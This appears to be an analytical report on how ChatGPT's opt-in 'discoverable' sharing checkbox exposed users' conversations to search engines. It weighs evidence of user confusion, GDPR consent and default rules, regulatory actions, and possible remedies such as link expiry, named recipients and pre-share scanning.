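The discoverable option is easy to defend. It was opt-in and mentioned web searches, and Goodwin notes that users had to choose a particular chat and tick the box by hand. According to Fast Company, OpenAI also warned users not to share sensitive information and let them delete their links at any time. Some people on X and the forum Hacker News were baffled that anyone could misunderstand the option.

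These points are a good answer to the charge that OpenAI secretly published users' chats, but they do not show that users understood what ticking the box would do. Users who misunderstood the box agreed only to what they thought it meant.

### Willison's reply

Willison thinks users had good reason to be confused. He calls "discoverable" insider jargon and prefers the line about web searches, but argues that even this line took a surprising amount of background knowledge to understand.

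A user had to know what a web address is, and that strangers who can't guess an address can still open it if they get hold of it. The user also had to understand that "web searches" meant Google, Bing and similar services, not a private search tool within the site. The two are easy to confuse because ChatGPT can search the web itself. Willison adds that users needed a rough idea of how search engines index some pages and not others, and how a site like ChatGPT can control this. Finally, they had to realise that anyone who found the link through a search could read the whole conversation.

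Even people who know all this may not read the window. Willison argues that people using an application look for the shortest path to their goal and skip whatever gets in the way. Many may have learned to say yes to any question.

His last argument is that the option made almost no sense. Very few people who want to send a chat to a friend also want it on Google. So a user who read the label carefully could reject the correct interpretation as absurd and assume the box did something more sensible, such as helping the friend find the chat.

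Willison's list of required knowledge is a little too long, because people don't need to know about indexes to understand a sentence like "Strangers will be able to find this chat on Google and read all of it". That wording would also make the innocent interpretation much less likely, but it would not help anyone who skips the text. Willison reasoned from experience and did not test the window on users, so it is unclear which of these mistakes was most common.

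### Criticism from Tobac and Véliz

Rachel Tobac, a cybersecurity analyst who runs SocialProof Security, told Fast Company that people expect to use tools like ChatGPT "completely privately". She said many do not fully grasp that these platforms have features that could expose their most private questions. This supports Willison's last argument, because someone who thinks of a chat as private will not expect an offer to publish it.

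Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, knew that ChatGPT conversations were not private but was still shocked to see them on Google. She pointed out that "not private" can mean many things. OpenAI storing a conversation is very different from a search engine showing it to strangers.

Véliz also said the incident further confirmed that OpenAI is not trustworthy and does not take privacy seriously. One opt-in feature, quickly withdrawn, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Her later criticism, quoted by Ars Technica, is more convincing. She said technology companies use the public as "guinea pigs", trying something out to "see if somebody complains". OpenAI called the option an experiment and ended it when people complained, but its public statements did not explain how it was checking whether users understood the box.

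### How many ticks were mistakes

No one has published a figure for the share of users who ticked the box by mistake. The best evidence that mistakes happened is OpenAI's explanation for removing the option, since the company had an interest in playing them down. CPO Magazine also reports that users complained the window did not make the indexing clear.

Press reports became more confident without offering a count. On 1 August, *‘My jaw hit the floor’* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that users appeared to have clicked the box without realising the consequences. Ten days later, the newspaper stated as fact that thousands had done so.

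The sensitive content of some chats also suggests that some users didn't mean to make them public, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT left users' names off the page by default, so a person could have knowingly published an account of addiction in the hope of helping others. Someone may also have published a harmless chat by mistake and never noticed or cared. OpenAI's records could show how many people ticked the box, but not what they thought it would do. A survey of those people would be more informative.

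Even a small error rate could expose thousands of chats. As a hypothetical example, if people used the sharing window 10 million times while the option existed and ticked the box by mistake 0.5% of the time, they would put 50,000 chats on the open web by accident.

If people ticked the box on purpose 0.1% of the time, that would add 10,000 chats, and mistakes would account for 50,000 of the 60,000 discoverable chats, or 83%. If they ticked it on purpose 2% of the time, the same number of mistakes would make up only 20% of the total. An error rate that is tolerable for a popular option can therefore mean that most uses of an unpopular one are accidents. Better wording that halved the error rate would still leave 25,000 chats exposed by mistake.

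### Meta AI's public feed

Meta's chatbot app, which has a public feed of users' conversations, is a partial test of whether clear wording is enough. Fast Company reports that critics doubted whether users understood the dangers of sharing private information there, and that personal details later appeared on the feed.

Willison published a screenshot of Meta's sharing window, which let users either post a conversation to the public feed "so anyone can see it" or create a link for specific people. He considers this wording excellent. Yet Futurism had reported in June 2025 that people did not realise the app was making their conversations public. Willison concludes that when an app has millions of users, some will click things without understanding the consequences.

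The comparison is strong evidence only if the users in June saw the same words as Willison, who took his screenshot on 3 August and acknowledges that Meta might have recently changed the text. If the mistakes happened under a worse version, we can learn little from them about how well the clear one works.

According to CPO Magazine, Meta dealt with the problem by changing the feed to show only posts that its staff had created or approved. This means a person checks a user's post before the public sees it, which protects even users who never read the window.

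### What European law requires

The main European rule on default settings is Article 25(2) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons", a phrase that clearly covers Google's users.

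OpenAI has a good argument that it met this rule, at least for the user's own data, because ticking the box was an intervention by the user. PANELFIT's *Analysis of Data Protection by Default in Art. 25(2) GDPR* uses the example of a social network whose privacy settings range from close friends to everybody. By that comparison, OpenAI's default was the narrower setting.

Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* explains that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that silence or a pre-ticked box is not enough. The discoverable option did fairly well on three of these requirements. Users were free to refuse because the link worked without the tick, the box dealt only with search, and ticking it was a clear action. The option was weaker on informed consent, because many users may not have known what they were agreeing to.

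Article 7 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. OpenAI could presumably produce a record of each tick and a screenshot of the window. A regulator would then have to decide whether an ordinary user could have understood that window, the question Willison raises. Article 7 applies only where consent is the legal basis for using the data, and OpenAI may have relied on a different one.

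### People named in a chat

Even a fully informed user could expose someone else by sharing a chat. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that shared chats routinely contained enough detail to identify the user or people the user mentioned.

Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person whose data are involved. A woman who ticks the box can consent to publishing her own medical history, but not her brother's. OpenAI's argument about Article 25(2) is also weaker here, since the brother did not intervene. But a regulator might not read the rule that way.

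The brother is also less able to fix the problem, because he may not know the chat exists and cannot delete a link from his sister's account. Clearer wording would help him only if it prompted his sister to think about him before she ticked the box.

### Regulators and courts

No regulatory or court action over the indexed chats appears in public sources in English, Italian, German, Dutch or Korean. There may have been action in France or by a US agency, or complaints that a regulator has not announced.

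Ireland's Data Protection Commission is OpenAI's lead supervisor under EU privacy law. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries for the year, none of them about OpenAI. But according to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the commission reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment for another product, ChatGPT Agent, asked for a demonstration and secured clearer information for users before the EU launch in July 2025. A similar review of the discoverable option might have caught the problem with the checkbox.

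Other known cases against OpenAI concern different conduct:

- The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, dealt with OpenAI's challenge to a decision that Italy's privacy regulator made in November 2024, before the option's known dates. The regulator's objections concerned a data breach in March 2023, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy and age checks.
- The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
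- A proposed class action in California, reported by PPC Land (2026), alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries to Meta and Google.

Whether the checkbox met the GDPR's standard for informed consent therefore remains untested.

### Comparing the remedies

OpenAI and its competitors already offer some possible remedies. DuckDuckGo's help page *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* describes two of them. Mollaeefar and colleagues propose others, including scanning chats before users share them, but did not test whether any of these changes what users do.

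| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence | ChatGPT in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search option | Mistaken ticks | Willing publishers must go elsewhere | Removes the mistake entirely, but Claude's chats were indexed without such an option | Yes |
| Separate publishing step with a preview | Confusing sending with publishing | More steps | Meta's separate button gives unclear evidence | Preview, but no publishing step |
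| Named recipients | Forwarded or posted links | Readers must sign in | OpenAI restricts links by workspace | Not for individuals |
| Expiry dates | Forgotten links | Useful links stop working | Duck.ai uses 30 days, with no published results | No |
| Sharing one answer | Forgotten earlier messages | Readers lose context | ChatGPT and Duck.ai offer it, with no published results | Yes, where available |
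| Scanning before sharing | Unnoticed personal details | False alarms | Accuracy figures from 200 chats | Help page describes none |
| Later reminders | Forgotten links and unnoticed mistakes | More notifications | No published test | Help page describes none |

Removing the search option was the right first step. Willison argues that the option could harm everyone else far more than it helped the tiny group of users who valued it, and those few can easily post a conversation on a blog. Removal prevents mistaken ticks but does nothing about links that people post publicly.

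If OpenAI brings publishing back, it should keep it out of the window where people copy a link for a friend. A separate page could show the whole conversation as strangers would see it, with a button that says "Publish to the web". ChatGPT already has a similar preview, which OpenAI tells users to review before sending a link, partly because some older versions of the sharing feature may show the creator's name. In June 2026, however, OpenAI promised the preview only for the desktop website and said phones might open their own sharing menu instead. Users in a hurry can also scroll past a long preview as easily as they can skip a label.

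For chats meant for one person, the most effective change would be to let users name who can open them. Readers would have to sign in, so a search engine could not fetch the page, and the chat's privacy would no longer depend on noindex or on nobody posting the link. The recipient could still copy the text. OpenAI's help page listed no recipient permissions for personal accounts in June 2026, and it still lists none.

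OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says that people outside an organisation's workspace see an error if they open one of its shared links. OpenAI has therefore already built a form of access control, and the obstacle to offering it on personal accounts may be convenience more than technology. However, OpenAI's general help page warns that workspace links can include messages added after sharing, while the Enterprise page says that users must update the link first. Until OpenAI resolves this contradiction, employees would be wise to assume that colleagues can see later messages.

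An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts. Duck.ai deletes shared links after 30 days, although people who have saved the conversation keep their copies. If ChatGPT had done the same, and users had created discoverable links at a steady rate from 28 April, about two thirds of them would have stopped working before Fast Company's report on 30 July. Copies in web archives would have survived. Expiry would also break links that people keep as reference points for future discussions, a use OpenAI suggests. A 30-day default that users could extend would be a sensible compromise, but ChatGPT still has no expiry setting.

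Sharing a single answer is useful when someone wants to pass on a recipe or a piece of code from the end of a long conversation. It leaves out the earlier messages, where the user may have mentioned an illness or an employer. But the answer can repeat private details, and DuckDuckGo warns that shared responses can refer to information from uploaded files even though the files stay hidden.

Scanning is the only remedy on the list that could also alert users to details about other people. But in the experts' check, the system that Mollaeefar and colleagues built missed about three in ten of the chats with a privacy issue. If issues are rarer in everyday sharing than they were in that test, a larger share of its warnings would be false. People who see too many false alarms may start to ignore all warnings.

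A newer model would probably do better. The scan doesn't have to send chats to another company, since the researchers ran theirs on their own equipment. Duck.ai would have to scan on the user's device because DuckDuckGo cannot read the encrypted chats. For now, OpenAI leaves this check to users and advises them on its help page not to include health information, financial details or passwords in shared content.

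Mollaeefar and colleagues also call for warnings during the conversation and clearer education about how permanent and findable shared links are. A warning when someone types a password could prevent the disclosure, but it would also interrupt people who never intend to share the chat. General education is easier to provide, but users can ignore it more easily.

Reminders would take less work to add. ChatGPT already lists a user's shared links in the settings, but people who have forgotten a link, or never realised that strangers could find it, have no reason to look there. An email sent a day or a week after sharing could show the chat's name, who can open it and a button to delete the link.
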